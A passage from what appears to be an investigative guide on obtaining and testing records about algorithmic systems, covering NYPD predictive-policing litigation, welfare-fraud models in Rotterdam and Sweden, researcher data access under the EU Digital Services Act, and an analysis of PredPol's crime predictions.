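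The police produced some of the records only after the Brennan Center sued in December 2016. A year later, Judge Barbara Jaffe of the Supreme Court, New York County, which is a trial court, ruled on the rest in *Brennan Ctr. for Justice v New York City Police Dept* (2017). New York law requires an agency to give a specific justification for each exemption it claims, and most of the department's justifications were weak.

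**Trade secrets.** The police had tested products from three vendors for 45 days without buying any. A police director said in an affidavit that the vendors expected secrecy about their products and results, that they had signed confidentiality agreements, and that disclosure would deter other vendors. Jaffe found that the director had no evident expertise in the market, relied on hearsay, and was speculating about future vendors. A confidentiality agreement did not prove that disclosure would substantially harm a vendor. She ordered the police to release the emails with only social security and telephone numbers removed.

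**Security.** The police said that releasing the predictions and a senior official's notes on the system would endanger their computers, but they offered no expert evidence. Jaffe ordered the release of both, with details such as server locations and encryption removed. The Spanish government won twice with a similar argument because it had expert evidence, but lost when a court asked whether the experts' reasoning applied to BOSCO in particular. A requester facing an expert report should ask which weakness in this system the expert has identified, and preferably have another expert respond to the report.

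The police described the summary of the vendor trial as a draft that helped them reach a decision. New York law protects such deliberations from disclosure, so the judge, Jaffe, ordered the police to show her the summary privately before she decided how much to release. This is a useful compromise when neither side trusts the other's description of a document.

Redaction dealt with the privacy objection in New York, and in Spain the Supreme Court distinguished the program from the data it processes. Logs are harder to release because they consist of personal data. An agency can replace names with codes, but someone with an unusual combination of age, address and family may still be identifiable, so the requester may have to settle for summary tables.

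To challenge an agency's claim that it has no record, a requester apparently needs to name a place the agency hasn't searched. When the Brennan Center requested audits of the software, the police certified that they had searched diligently and found none. The Brennan Center doubted this because a 2009 policy mentioned audits and a paper by the official who built the system contained test statistics. Jaffe accepted the certificate for the places the police had searched and ordered a further search only of the Counterterrorism Bureau, which also used the system.

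Timing also affected the result. New York courts consider only the grounds an agency gave when it refused, so Jaffe ignored an argument about officers' safety that the police had raised too late. In the BOSCO case, by contrast, the National Court let the government add new grounds during the lawsuit. The Brennan Center first asked for the input data in its final written reply, where it also dropped its request for the algorithm and code. Jaffe said that the input data needed a new request. Civio's fallback request for only the part of the code that makes the decision also failed in the first court, because Civio raised it in its closing submissions.

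Jaffe gave the police 45 days to comply. In February 2018 the NYPD (2018) asked her to reconsider the order to release the emails and predictions, and she amended it in May. According to the Brennan Center, the police began producing documents in November 2018 and finished in April 2019, nearly three years after the request. The documents were so disorganized when they arrived that the Brennan Center (2021) published a timeline to make sense of them.

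The Brennan Center reported that the records showed the police had tested three commercial products, then built and used their own algorithms to help decide where to send officers. The records did not show whether the predictions were accurate or biased. Without the input data, nobody could tell whether a prediction for a block reflected the level of crime there or how heavily officers already patrolled it. The Intercept (2018) reported that researchers in other cities had used such data to reconstruct forecasting programs and found that the programs disproportionately affected communities of colour. The Brennan Center planned to file a new request for the input data.

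Records on the results of the predictions were also missing. The Brennan Center had asked how many investigations involving the software led to prosecutions or prevented crimes. In a later motion, it told the court that the police did not appear to have searched for this information.

### Testing welfare-fraud scores in Rotterdam and Sweden

Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit investigative newsroom in the Netherlands, investigated two systems that select welfare recipients for fraud checks. It obtained the model used in Rotterdam and the results of the checks in Sweden.

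Rotterdam used a model from 2017 to 2021 to rank roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by estimated risk of breaking the rules. Lighthouse Reports got the model and its training data through freedom of information requests, and analysed them with *WIRED* in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The city had trained the model on 12,707 earlier investigations. It used 315 pieces of information about each person and combined the results of 500 decision trees.

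The reporters could run the model themselves, so they changed one characteristic of a claimant at a time and checked how the score changed. The score rose if the claimant was a woman, had children or spoke poor Dutch. These tests are good evidence of how the model treated those characteristics, which no specification would have revealed because a training algorithm had set the weights. But they do not show how often the model was wrong about women or parents. The reporters could not fully work that out from the training data either, because it left out everyone the city had never investigated.

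Rotterdam told the reporters that it recognised part of their findings. It had already suspended the system in 2021, the same year the city's own Court of Audit warned that the model could produce biased results. The reporters' later test showed the problem in much more detail.

The Swedish social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, refused to explain how its model worked, saying this would help people cheat. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* instead got data from the Swedish Social Insurance Inspectorate, which supervises the agency and had collected records for a review it published in 2018. The records covered more than 6,000 people who had claimed a benefit for parents of sick children and whose claims the agency had checked in 2017. The model had selected some of these people, and the agency had picked others at random.

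The random group did not depend on whom the model had flagged, so the reporters could use it to estimate how common errors in claims were in each demographic group and compare that with whom the model had selected. They reported in 2024 that the model disproportionately selected women, people with foreign backgrounds, people on low incomes and people without a degree, and that it wrongly flagged some of these groups more often than others.

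Försäkringskassan replied that the system was lawful and that a member of staff examined every selected case before deciding it. Such review may well reduce the harm, but an innocent parent still has to go through the check. The reporters had some official support, because the inspectorate had concluded in 2018 that the model did not ensure equal treatment, though the agency had rejected the inspectorate's analysis as flawed. Both the reporters and the inspectorate used data from 2017, which may be a poor guide to the version running in 2024.

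### What each kind of record can prove

| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Who built the system, what they promised and who owns the data | Whether the system does what they promised |
| Specification and test cases | Whether the intended rules match the law | Whether the running program follows those rules |
| Validation study | How well the system did on the sample tested | How well it does on the agency's own cases |
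| Logs with outcomes | How often the system was wrong, and about whom | Why it was wrong |
| Source code of a rule-based program | What the program does with any given input | Whether the inputs are correct |
| Trained model | How the score responds to each characteristic | Whether the people it flags broke the rules |

Suppose a regulation gives a discount to households with an income of up to €12,000, and a family earning exactly €12,000 is refused. The specification may give the limit as "under €12,000", a mistake anyone can find by comparing it with the regulation. If the specification is right but a programmer typed the wrong symbol in the code, the investigator needs the code, or a test case at exactly €12,000 run on the live system. If the specification and code are both right, the tax database may contain last year's income of €13,000. The investigator could find that error from the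 logs and the family's own papers, but not from the code.

An investigator who mainly wants to know whether a system treats people correctly should therefore probably use the specification and test cases straight away and fight hardest for logs with outcomes, rather than code. Civio obtained an order for the specification and test cases five months after its request, but waited almost seven years for an order for the code. Pursuing the code was still reasonable, because the documents could not rule out further errors and Civio wanted a precedent.

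A request for a machine-learning system's "source code" may produce only the code that trains the model, which can be a few hundred lines of standard software and reveals almost nothing about what the model learned. The request has to name the trained model itself, the version of any software needed to run it, and the steps that prepare the data. Otherwise the agency can comply in full without giving the investigator anything to test.

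### How requests fail

Sometimes the agency doesn't have the data because a vendor runs the system on its own servers and sends the agency only the results. Records laws generally cover what a public body holds or controls. If the contract gives the agency a right to the logs, the investigator can ask the agency to use it. Approaching several customers of the same vendor, as The Markup did with police departments, can also help, since one may release what another refuses. The BOSCO judgment is less helpful here because the court gave weight to the state having written the program. A vendor that sells its software has a stronger claim that disclosure would harm it commercially.

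In other cases, nobody made the record. Freedom of information laws usually don't require an agency to carry out a new study, so a request for an audit fails if no one did one. The agency's answer can still be useful. If a police force claims that its predictions reduce crime but certifies that it has no evaluation of them, the public learns that the force can't support its claim with one. The force doesn't know how good its predictions are, though this doesn't show that they are bad.

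Agencies also ignore orders to disclose. Civio counted 324 transparency rulings that Spain's central government had failed to follow between 2015 and March 2025, and another 942 at the regional and local levels. It argues that agencies ignore these rulings because they face no consequences for doing so. A requester may have to go back to court to enforce a ruling, so it helps to budget for that from the start.

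The records may also arrive after the agency has stopped using the system. Spain's national police stopped using VeriPol, a program for spotting false crime reports, in October 2024, and Civio published its investigation in 2025. Rotterdam had suspended its model about two years before the reporters published their test. Late evidence may still help people who want a past decision reversed, but only if the agency has kept the logs, which is another reason to ask at the outset that it preserve them.

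## Getting data from online platforms

Freedom of information laws cover public bodies, so nobody can use them to find out what Instagram showed voters. For years, researchers depended on whatever data the platforms chose to offer. Twitter (now X) was among the more generous. It gave thousands of academics free use of its API, an interface that lets programs request data in bulk, and let them collect up to 10 million posts a month, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025). Twitter ended that programme in spring 2023.

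By then the European Union had passed the Digital Services Act (DSA), which gives researchers a legal claim to some of this data. X has contested nearly every part of that claim. Lawyers have learned most of what they know about how the claim works from X's disputes with the European Commission and with one research group.

### Two routes under Article 40

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two routes to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

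| | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Anything publicly accessible in the platform's interface, in real time where technically possible | Non-public data, such as records of what the platform recommended to whom |
| Who assesses the application | The platform | A national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator |
| Who can apply | Any researcher who meets the conditions, with or without an institution | Only researchers affiliated to a research organisation |
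| In use since | 2023 | October 2025 |

On both routes, applicants must show that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure and confidential. They must disclose who funds the research and explain why they need the requested data for the requested length of time. The research must also help detect, identify or understand "systemic risks" in the EU, a broad category that includes the spread of illegal content and threats to elections and fundamental rights. Researchers who want non-public data must also commit to publishing their results free of charge.

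The right route depends on the claim. An investigator who thinks a network of fake accounts is posting about an election needs the posts, which are public. Someone who thinks the platform's recommendation system is promoting those posts needs to know how often the platform showed them and to whom. That usually requires the second route or an experiment with sock-puppet accounts.

For non-public data, a researcher needs approval from the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU headquarters, often Ireland. The coordinator then sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes within 15 days if it doesn't hold the data, or if handing it over would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. Researchers could use this route only once the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) had set out the technical conditions. Digital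 Watch's *EU advances DSA researcher access with platform roundtable* describes coordinators assessing applications and platforms making catalogues of their data available, so it is too early to judge how well this works.

For public data, the platform decides which applicants qualify for access. This is quicker in principle because no regulator has to approve the request, but it gives the platform an opportunity to reject potential critics.

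### How X screened researchers

The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, sent it preliminary findings in July 2024, and fined it €120 million on 5 December 2025, the first fine under the DSA. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that €40 million of this was for obstructing researchers. The fine also covered X's blue checkmarks and its public archive of advertisements. The reasoning became public in January 2026, when the Republican-led US House judiciary committee posted a redacted copy of the decision. The Commission published its own version in May, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026).

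X's obligations began on 28 August 2023. X said that for the first ten weeks, researchers could either buy API access or write to a general email address for EU questions. None of the researchers the Commission interviewed had known they could apply for free access at that address. X put an application form online on 9 November and received 143 applications by the end of the year, but approved none until 26 January 2024. By 8 May it had admitted 12 researchers.

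Marsh and Seiling found an acceptance rate of 4.7 per cent for May 2024 in the EU's decision on X, one of the few such figures left unredacted. *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) gives a rejection rate of 95.8 per cent for the same month. The two rates add up to 100.5 per cent, so they can't both be exact shares of the same applications. Either way, X turned away about 19 out of 20 applicants.

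A low acceptance rate doesn't show that X was wrong to reject people. If only 5 per cent of applicants had qualified, perfect screening would have produced much the same rate. X made roughly this objection, saying that the Commission had never assessed whether the rejected applications deserved approval. The Commission had listed 12 applications that X rejected solely because of their purpose, and analysed four in depth, chosen because X's reasoning looked particularly flawed. Cases chosen this way can prove that X made mistakes, but not how often. To measure how often, the Commission would have needed experts to reassess a random sample of rejections without knowing X's reasons.

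It could do without an error rate because much of its case rested on X's own rules and emails. It found four failures.

The first was an overly strict reading of who qualifies. X instructed staff in an internal checklist to reject applicants without a suitable affiliation, although Article 40(12) does not require one. X also rejected at least two researchers for being based outside the EU, though both wanted to study risks inside it. X replied that it had rejected them because their research lacked a link to the EU, and that it had admitted a team with some members from outside the EU. But after four months of questions, X had told one of the rejected researchers by email that it limited access to organisations located in the EU.

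X and the Commission also disagreed about the word "solely". The law says that researchers must use the data solely for research that contributes to understanding systemic risks in the EU. X took this to mean that the whole project had to be directly and exclusively about such risks. Marsh and Seiling explain that this reading would let X reject someone who collects posts about elections worldwide to learn how foreign actors might target European ones. The Commission held that "solely" limits what researchers do with the data, and that a project can be broader if this helps them understand the European risk. X's reading makes "contributes" hard to explain, though it isn't absurd, since "solely" must exclude something. The reading also affected the researchers X accepted. One told the Commission that they had written a proposal so narrow that X could not refuse it, and that X then asked three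 times for confirmation that it was only about misinformation in elections.

The second failure was the review process. Three employees handled the applications alongside other duties. Most rejections were a standard sentence naming the condition the applicant had failed, with a note that nobody would read replies. X said the law did not require it to give more detailed reasons. The application form didn't send applicants a copy of their answers, although X could have switched that on in Google Forms. Anyone applying to a platform should therefore save a copy of the application before submitting it and keep every later email.

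The third was the amount of data. Successful applicants got 1 million posts a month, a tenth of what Twitter used to allow. X replied that some applicants had asked for less, that other platforms were stricter, and that regulators would discourage companies from being generous if they turned past generosity into a legal minimum. The last point is fair, but it does not show that 1 million posts were enough for a particular project. X had refused larger quotas even to approved researchers who asked for them. The Commission had also criticised X for limiting access to six months, but according to Marsh and Seiling it did not find a breach on this point. By the time X replied to the preliminary findings, it had extended access for all four researchers who asked.

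The fourth was X's ban on scraping, the use of software to collect what a website displays. X said its terms allowed scraping with permission and that no researcher had asked for permission. The Commission held that a contractual ban contradicts Article 40(12) and that eligible researchers don't need permission in advance.

X's most general defence was that the European Commission had not yet issued the detailed rules Article 40 called for, so X had to interpret vague conditions cautiously. The Commission answered that those rules concern only non-public data. The text seems to support this, since it refers to paragraph 4 and not to paragraph 12. More guidance would still have helped, and researchers had asked for it too.

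### X's complaint about the evidence

In this case it was the deployer that couldn't access the files. X complained that the Commission had let only X's outside advisers see the full case file, in a supervised room that was open for five working days. The room had four laptops with no internet connection, two of which crashed. X also said that the Commission had been able to steer what people said by relying on interviews and writing the notes afterwards, and that some documents were missing from the file.

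The Commission replied that it had given X every document cited in the preliminary findings one day after X asked. The room was for the rest of the file, about 3,800 documents, of which five had redactions. The advisers could have seen those five unredacted but declined, and they did not ask for more time. The Commission also pointed out that companies in its antitrust cases get less access, because even their outside advisers cannot see confidential material.

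Reviewing 3,800 documents in five days means reading 760 a day, which is too many for anyone to read carefully. X's complaint is weaker because its advisers didn't ask for an extension, though X says extra days would not have solved its main problem, which was that its own staff could not examine the documents. Its criticism of the interviews also has some merit, because people can be penalized for misleading the Commission when they answer a formal request for information, but not in an interview. But the most damaging evidence about researcher access came from X's own checklists, emails and spreadsheets, which X had all along.

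### The action plan and the appeal

*X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers* (Samuel, 2026) describes X's first proposed remedies as inadequate. In mid-July 2026 the European Commission accepted a revised plan. The Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) lists X's promises on researcher access: it will screen applications faster and better, provide data free of charge, and change its terms so that they no longer forbid eligible researchers to scrape public data. An external auditor will then check the changes, and X must follow any recommendations.

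A month earlier, the European Board for Digital Services, which consists of the national coordinators, had judged the plan insufficient. It considered the changes partially adequate but objected to the audit arrangements. The Commission responded by clarifying several points that X has to take into account. X has six months, until January 2027, to carry out the plan, and the audit comes after that.

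The Board had good reason to worry about the audit. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) points out that auditors under the DSA have mostly checked whether procedures exist, and that X changed auditors after receiving the only critical report in the first round. An auditor could confirm that X has an application form, a fee waiver and new terms without finding out whether a qualified researcher gets usable data. A better test would be to submit applications that clearly meet the conditions and measure how many X approves, how quickly, and what data it supplies.

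Researchers have begun collecting evidence of this kind. Samuel describes a tracker to which they can submit their correspondence with platforms. At the end of July, it contained no cases in which X had granted direct access. This may overstate how often X refuses, because people with a grievance are probably more likely to submit their emails. The tracker also evidently misses some successes, since X had admitted 12 researchers by May 2024. X had made a similar, reasonable objection to an earlier survey by the same researchers.

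The fine is also under appeal at the EU's General Court, where X's companies and Elon Musk filed separate actions in February 2026. X.AI Holdings, X's parent company, makes eight arguments in its action, which EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) summarises. It repeats the complaint about access to the file and argues that the Commission read Article 40(12) too broadly. Most of its other arguments concern who is liable and how the Commission set the fine. X.AI does not use any of the eight to dispute how X treated the applicants. If it wins, it will therefore probably be because the law did not require what the Commission said it did, or because the procedure was unfair.

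In September the American government asked to join the case on X's side. *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (US Department of Justice, 2026) objects mainly to the Commission holding Musk and his other American companies liable. A Commission spokesman responded that the Commission had "a solid case" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The Coalition for Independent Technology Research has also asked to intervene, because a ruling on Article 40(12) would affect researchers' access to every large platform.

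### Suing for the data

Fining a platform doesn't give a researcher the data they applied for. Under Article 21 of the DSA, users can challenge a moderation decision before a dispute body, but researchers have no equivalent when a platform refuses their application. Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a non-profit research organisation in Berlin, went to court instead.

DRI's first attempt, over data on German elections, failed because it had waited too long. It had asked for an interim order, which a court can grant within weeks but only if the matter is urgent. German courts tend to decide that a matter isn't urgent if the applicant has let more than a month or two pass. Researchers can therefore lose their case by waiting for a platform that takes months to answer.

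DRI then planned a study of foreign interference and fake accounts around the Hungarian elections of April 2026. This time it set X strict deadlines and sued as soon as X refused. The regional court in Berlin dismissed the case because it thought DRI should have sued in Ireland, where X has its European headquarters. A different judge of the same court had accepted jurisdiction in the first case.

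On 17 February 2026 Berlin's higher regional court, the Kammergericht, reversed that decision and ordered X to give DRI access to its public data through the API until 30 June, without any quota. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) explain the reasoning in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*. Their account comes from the winning side, as they work for DRI and for the Society for Civil Rights, the legal non-profit that supported the case.

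EU law normally requires a claimant to sue a company where it is established, but makes an exception for torts, meaning wrongful acts that cause harm. The court treated the refusal of data as a tort, so DRI could sue in Berlin. This matters because most large platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland, where litigation is expensive and losing can ruin a small organisation.

The court also held that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right they can enforce themselves, without waiting for the Commission. X argued that only individuals could be researchers and that DRI was an activist organisation with political aims. The court rejected both arguments, noting that the DSA does not restrict the term to individuals. X also called DRI's data protection measures insufficient, without saying why. The court found that DRI had adequately described who would see the data and how DRI would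 secure it.

The judgment is final, according to *Data access under the DSA* by Hausfeld, the law firm that represented DRI. The judgment doesn't bind other courts in Germany or elsewhere in the EU, although German courts often follow higher courts in practice.

The court ruled that DRI was entitled to the data, but it could not decide whether anyone had interfered in the Hungarian elections. When Alvarado Rincón and colleagues described their victory in March, they did not report that X had complied, and they reported no findings from the data. By the date of the order, nearly seven weeks of the six-month period DRI wanted to study had passed.

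### When the supplied data is incomplete

Researchers who get data still have to find out whether it is complete. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that burdensome procedures at Meta, for Facebook and Instagram, and at TikTok often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. Meta denied any breach, and TikTok said that the DSA's demands were in tension with data protection law. Preliminary findings are provisional, and the companies can reply before the Commission decides. Digital Watch reported that the Commission's later list of its enforcement actions on research included only one non-compliance decision, against X.

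Bekavac and Palmieri, doctoral researchers at the University of St. Gallen, describe an audit that measured the problem. Their team ran sock-puppet accounts on Instagram and TikTok during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 German federal election. They recorded every post that Instagram's Explore page and TikTok's For You feed delivered to these accounts, along with the accompanying technical information. They then requested the same posts through the companies' official research interfaces, the Meta Content Library and the TikTok Research API.

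On Instagram, 49.35 per cent of the posts were unavailable because they came from accounts with too few followers to meet Meta's threshold. Both interfaces can take up to four days to add new material, so they never include Stories and live streams that disappear within 24 hours. On TikTok, between 17.7 and 23.3 per cent of the posts became unavailable within weeks, often because TikTok had removed them for breaking its rules. The rate was about twice as high for political posts.

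The available posts came with much less information. TikTok sent 186 parameters about a post to a user's browser but only 32 to researchers, and Instagram sent 236 and 100. According to Bekavac and Palmieri, the missing fields included moderation labels, signs that the platform had reduced a post's reach, and labels for AI-generated content, all of which an investigator would need to study how the platform treats posts. The counts still exaggerate the loss if many of the other missing fields contain trivial technical details.

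Sock-puppet accounts receive only a small and somewhat artificial sample of what a platform shows people, so the share of missing posts could be quite different for ordinary users, but it would have to be very different to make the gap harmless. Suppose that half the posts in a feed come from large accounts and half from small ones, and that 2 per cent of the posts from large accounts and 6 per cent of those from small accounts are misleading. A researcher using an interface that covers only large accounts would report that 2 per cent of posts were misleading, when the true figure for the feed was 4 per cent. Collecting more posts through the same interface would make the researcher more confident in the wrong figure.

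X's archive of advertisements had a similar gap. Fabbri reports that a French research institute checked ads that X had shown to a sample of French users in 2023 and 2024, and found only 58 per cent of them in the archive. This is probably because the archive loses the ads of suspended or deleted accounts. If so, it is probably least complete for scams, since X suspends accounts for running them.

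Facebook made the best-known mistake in sharing platform data with researchers. From 2020, through Social Science One, a partnership with academics, it gave them a very large dataset on how people viewed and shared web links. In August 2021, Facebook separately published a report on its most widely viewed content. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, compared the two and found that the numbers did not match. Facebook then admitted that the researchers' data had left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it could not detect. It apologised and called this a technical error.

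Researchers had been working with the faulty data for well over a year. They would have had trouble finding the error from the data alone, because a file that leaves out half the users can still be internally consistent. Giglietto found it because Facebook had published a second set of figures on the same activity. The error could also have distorted studies of political misinformation in ways that adjusting for the number of missing users would not fix, because people with no detectable politics may well read and share different news from committed partisans.

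There is no sign that Facebook did this on purpose, and a company trying to mislead researchers would hardly have published the figures that exposed it. But an honest mistake can still ruin a study, so before relying on a platform's data, investigators should collect a few hundred posts or ads independently, look each one up in the official data, and publish the share that is missing. If the missing items have something in common, such as coming from small accounts or having been removed, the study's results apply only to the rest.

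### Scraping and donated data

Checks like these depend on data that the platform did not supply. Researchers can scrape it or ask users to donate what they see, usually by installing a browser extension. Platforms' terms of service tend to forbid both.

A platform's terms can stop research even if the platform never sues. Researchers told the Commission that university ethics boards are reluctant to approve projects that break these terms, and that journals may refuse to publish the results. Lawsuits and threats can also stop research. Meta stopped AlgorithmWatch's study of Instagram, which used data donated by volunteers, by threatening to act against it.

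The best-known dispute over donated data in the United States, which has no equivalent of Article 40, involved the Ad Observatory at New York University. Its researchers, led by Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, offered a browser extension that copied the political ads volunteers saw on Facebook and the reasons Facebook gave for showing them. Facebook's public ad archive did not include that targeting information. Facebook demanded in October 2020 that the researchers stop, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which cut off their access to its official research tools.

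Facebook said that the extension collected information about people who had not agreed to it, and that Facebook was acting in line with a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, whose ads were already public. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect personal posts or information about friends. Two days after the shutdown, an FTC official wrote to Facebook that the order did not bar exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook then conceded that the order had not forced it to disable the accounts. No court ruled on the dispute.

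In July 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that had published reports on hate speech on the platform. X said that CCDH had scraped posts in breach of X's terms and had used someone else's login to a commercial monitoring service to obtain other data. X demanded compensation for the advertisers it had lost.

Judge Charles Breyer of the federal district court in San Francisco dismissed the case in March 2024. He found that X was trying to punish CCDH for its speech. The advertisers had left because of what CCDH published, so X could not claim the lost revenue as damage caused by the scraping. X had not sued for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false, so the court never examined whether CCDH's figures were right. X appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

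A researcher who won such a case in the United States would still have no right to the data, and might have paid lawyers for years. In the EU, the Commission's decision and X's promise to change its terms give eligible researchers a much stronger defence against a claim for breach of contract. But Bekavac and Palmieri note that X has promised only to stop forbidding scraping in its terms. It could still block scraping software. Marsh and Seiling expect that researchers would then have to contact X and prove that they qualify.

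The platforms' privacy arguments are stronger than this history might suggest. Facebook let an academic's personality quiz collect data on the friends of people who took it, and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica ended up with data on as many as 87 million users, nearly all of whom had never seen the quiz. X points out that users delete posts and may not want a researcher to keep them, and that someone with millions of public posts can infer things that no single post reveals. It also cites Clearview, which built a facial recognition database from photographs scraped from social media. A hostile government could also pose as a research institute to obtain user data.

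However, X sold much the same access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month (Marsh and Seiling; Bekavac and Palmieri). This doesn't fully answer the objection, because paying customers accept a contract that limits what they may do with the data. But it suggests that X considered such a contract sufficient protection, and researchers can sign one too.

The privacy concerns are therefore a better argument for putting conditions on access than for refusing it. An investigator can collect only the fields the question requires, replace names with codes, keep the raw data on a secured machine, and delete it on a set date. Deleted posts are harder to handle, because a study of how well a platform removes illegal content has to include posts the platform has taken down, but a user who regrets a post has a good claim to have it forgotten. The investigator often can't tell which posts were removed by the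 platform and which by the user, because research interfaces tend to leave that information out.

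## Comparing predictions with what later happened

Some systems forecast events, such as a burglary on a particular block tonight or a dangerous infection in a particular patient. Anyone who has the forecasts can later compare them with what happened, but the results can be hard to interpret. The founders of PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to American police departments, found that its algorithm predicted up to about twice as much crime as professional analysts did. Journalists later found that less than half a per cent of its predictions for one city came true, and both findings are probably right.

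### Setting up a fair comparison

The investigator first has to save a dated copy of the predictions before the events happen, because scores recalculated later may include information that nobody had at the time.

Outcome records should come from people whom the forecasts did not influence. Police crime reports are only partly independent, because officers who patrol where crime was forecast can notice offences they would otherwise have missed. The reports are also incomplete, since most victims of violent crime in the United States don't go to the police.

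The investigator then sets the rule for what counts as a match. If a forecast is for a 500-by-500-foot square and a robbery happens across the street ten minutes after the shift ends, the two sides will disagree about whether it was a hit. Widening the square to 600 feet on each side adds 44 per cent to its area, so even a useless forecast will get more hits.

A hit rate means little without a baseline, which is the result a simpler method would have achieved. For crime forecasts, the weakest baseline is boxes placed at random on a map. A map of the streets with the most crime last year is much harder to beat, and so is the judgement of an experienced officer.

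Crime forecasts are also hard to check because police who act on them may prevent the predicted crimes. Suppose that ten robberies would have happened in the predicted places, but police visits prevent six of them. The records then show four hits, and more effective patrols would make the forecast look even less accurate. An investigator can get around this by testing forecasts that nobody acts on, or by leaving out the places that officers visited. Both methods require knowing where the officers went.

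### Millions of predictions on an open server

PredPol, which renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, used the time, place and type of past crime reports to predict crime, marking boxes on a map for each police shift. Officers were supposed to visit the boxes when they had time. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), an investigation with the technology site Gizmodo, analysed 5.9 million of these predictions, made for 38 agencies over nearly three years. The journalists found them on an unsecured server through a link on the Los Angeles police website.

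In at least 32 of the 38 places, the most heavily targeted neighbourhoods had a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the place as a whole. The pattern was weaker across all neighbourhoods, where the median correlation between the number of predictions and the Black share of the population was 0.16.

The company accepted that the reports "appeared to be generated by PredPol" but called the data "incomplete" and "erroneous". It never explained "incomplete", though the journalists themselves said they had probably missed at least one department. For "erroneous" it gave two reasons:

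- The data for at least 20 departments included predictions that the company had made for internal testing after the department stopped using the software. The Markup had already found the wrong dates, in exactly 20 departments, and removed those predictions. It offered to show the company the dates it had used.
- The police in Jacksonville, Texas, had entered too many shifts, which produced extra predictions. The journalists kept these because the police had actually received them.

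The Jacksonville objection is a fair reason to be cautious about the figures for that town, but problems in one town can't explain a pattern in 32 places. The company then offered the journalists free use of its software on public crime data if they dropped the data they had. The journalists declined, and the company stopped answering them.

The chief executive, Brian MacDonald, also said that neighbourhoods got more boxes because their residents reported more crime. This doesn't contradict the finding, which was about where the predictions fell. The journalists needed patrol records to find out whether the predictions were any good, so they asked all 38 departments for them. Most refused or said they had none. Portage, Michigan, sent two days' worth. Only Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied enough, but its records showed so few visits to the boxes that the journalists assumed the records were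 incomplete.

### What happened in Plainfield

Plainfield officials told the reporters near the end of their reporting that nothing was missing. The department had paid for the software but hardly used it. This made Plainfield a nearly perfect place to test the predictions, because the police had rarely acted on them.

The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*, published in 2023, compared the predictions for 25 February to 18 December 2018 with the city's crime reports. The company had made 23,760 predictions, or 80 a day. The journalists removed the 129 that coincided with a police visit, leaving 23,631. They counted a prediction as correct if someone reported a crime of the predicted type inside the box during the shift, which lasted 11 hours and 15 minutes. The boxes on the company's maps were slightly irregular, so the journalists used 600-foot squares,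 which favoured the company. Fewer than 100 of the 23,631 predictions were correct.

The main threat to this result is that officers may have followed the predictions without anyone recording it. Geolitica's website quoted a Plainfield sergeant who said he trained over 100 officers to patrol the boxes and loved the results. A department captain said he did not know how the sergeant had reached that conclusion, and the journalists couldn't reach the sergeant, who had retired. The department said its records depended on officers radioing in their positions, in which case they would miss some visits. But unrecorded patrols would have had to prevent a great deal of crime to change the result, and Plainfield had only 336 reported crimes of the predicted types in the whole period.

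Geolitica, which was about to close, did not respond to the findings. SoundThinking, which makes ShotSpotter, had hired Geolitica's engineers but said it had not bought the prediction code, so no company was left to defend the predictions.

### What random boxes would have achieved

The Markup wrote that the software did "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map", but it did not calculate how well the darts would do. The published figures allow a rough estimate. For a box placed at random, the expected number of matching crimes is

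*n* × (*a* / *A*) × (*h* / *H*),

where *n* is the number of reported crimes of the predicted type, *a* and *A* are the areas of the box and the city, and *h* and *H* are the lengths of the shift and of the whole period.

Plainfield covers about 6 square miles, or 167 million square feet, and a 600-foot box covers 360,000 square feet. The period lasted 297 days, or 7,128 hours. For robbery and aggravated assault, which the software combined, *n* is 139. A random box would therefore match an average of 0.00047 crimes, or about one crime per 2,100 boxes. Multiplying that average by the number of predictions gives the expected total.

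| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions without a police visit | 5,722 | 10,104 |
| Reported crimes | 139 | 116 |
| Crimes inside a matching box | 20 | 8 |
| Crimes expected with random boxes | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Share of predictions that matched | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Highest possible share, at one prediction per crime | 2.4% | 1.1% |

The software's boxes contained about seven times as many robberies and assaults as random boxes would have. They contained twice as many burglaries, but with numbers this small, random boxes would do as well about one time in 20.

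The estimate assumes that a crime is equally likely anywhere in the city and at any hour. If robberies and burglaries could happen in only half of Plainfield, and the random boxes were placed only there, the expected numbers would double. The software would still predict nearly four times as many robberies as the random boxes, but it would no longer predict more burglaries.

The last row of the table explains much of the low hit rate. The company made about 41 predictions for every robbery or assault, so fewer than 3 in 100 would have matched even if every such crime had fallen inside exactly one box. A hit rate under 0.5 per cent shows that the predictions were nearly useless for catching anyone, though not that the software was guessing. Only one robbery or assault prediction in 179 came true at any point in an 11-hour shift, so an officer who spent 20 minutes in each box would be there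 at the right moment about once in 6,000 visits.

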